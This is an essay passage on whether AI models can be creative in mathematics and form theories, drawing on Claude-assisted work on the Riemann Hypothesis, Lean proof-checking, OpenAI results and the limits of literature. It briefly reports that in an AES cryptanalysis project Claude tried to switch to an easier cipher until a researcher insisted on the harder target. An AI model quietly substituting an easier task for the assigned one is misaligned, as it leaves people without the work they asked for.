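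On this description, the proof is what Boden calls combinational creativity, on an enormous scale. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, goes further and says that, so far as he has heard, it introduced no new techniques or concepts. But Marcus wrote this two days after the announcement, and Alpöge's account refers to new ideas from Fourier analysis. Williams says the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

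### What people and proof-checkers supplied

Marcus mainly objects that the result depended on help that is rarely available. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months. Lean could check the steps and came with a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written over several years. Medicine and business have no similar checker or library.

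The objection about guidance is sound for this proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says the result seems to have required its human guide's expertise, but adds that other recent AI results did not. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October, and according to Torres, most came from a single prompt. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had stood for 80 years. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, observed that the model used difficult mathematics by humans but that no human deserved credit for the solution. Training on human writing evidently didn't limit the model to repeating what Erdős had believed.

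The objection about checking is harder to answer, because all these successes came in fields where experts can eventually settle whether a result is right. The AES attack shows that the check need not be automatic, but also that a slow check can take a lot of work.

People also chose the problems, though there is some evidence that models can find worthwhile questions while working on them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that someone had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved a related result as an unintended by-product. This raised the share of the relevant zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

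Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) contains a transcript from one of the copies of Claude that worked on the problem. This copy found that the approach suggested in its instructions, which another copy had written, did not work. It then used the same mathematical object to reach a result by a method that was not in the instructions. In the maze experiments, this would correspond to leaving a dead end without being told to.

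The AES work suggests the opposite. Without guidance, Claude looked for simple attacks and then tried to switch to a different cipher, and a researcher had to insist on the harder target. That looks like a preference for safe questions. A few episodes can't establish how models choose problems in general. A proper test would let them choose their own and would follow the results for years.

A theory has to help people understand why many facts are true, so forming one requires more than getting a correct answer. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight and that the recent AI proofs have not done so. They want to redefine "proof" to require insight, which seems unnecessary, since an argument can be correct before anyone understands it. But they are right that understanding is a separate achievement. McBurnett (2026),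 in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Alpöge expects people to simplify the proof greatly. If an AI system found the short explanation inside the 17 million lines, that would be much better evidence that such systems can form theories. The system's success would also be harder to verify, because Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it is illuminating.

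Literature is the least favourable case for a narrow model, because there is no test that a good novel has to pass and no editor can read 300,000 drafts to find the best one. Repetition also makes each work less valuable. If ten copies of a model write stories about the same lighthouse, each story is worth less because of the others, whereas if they all find the same proof, the theorem is still true and only the work of nine copies is wasted.
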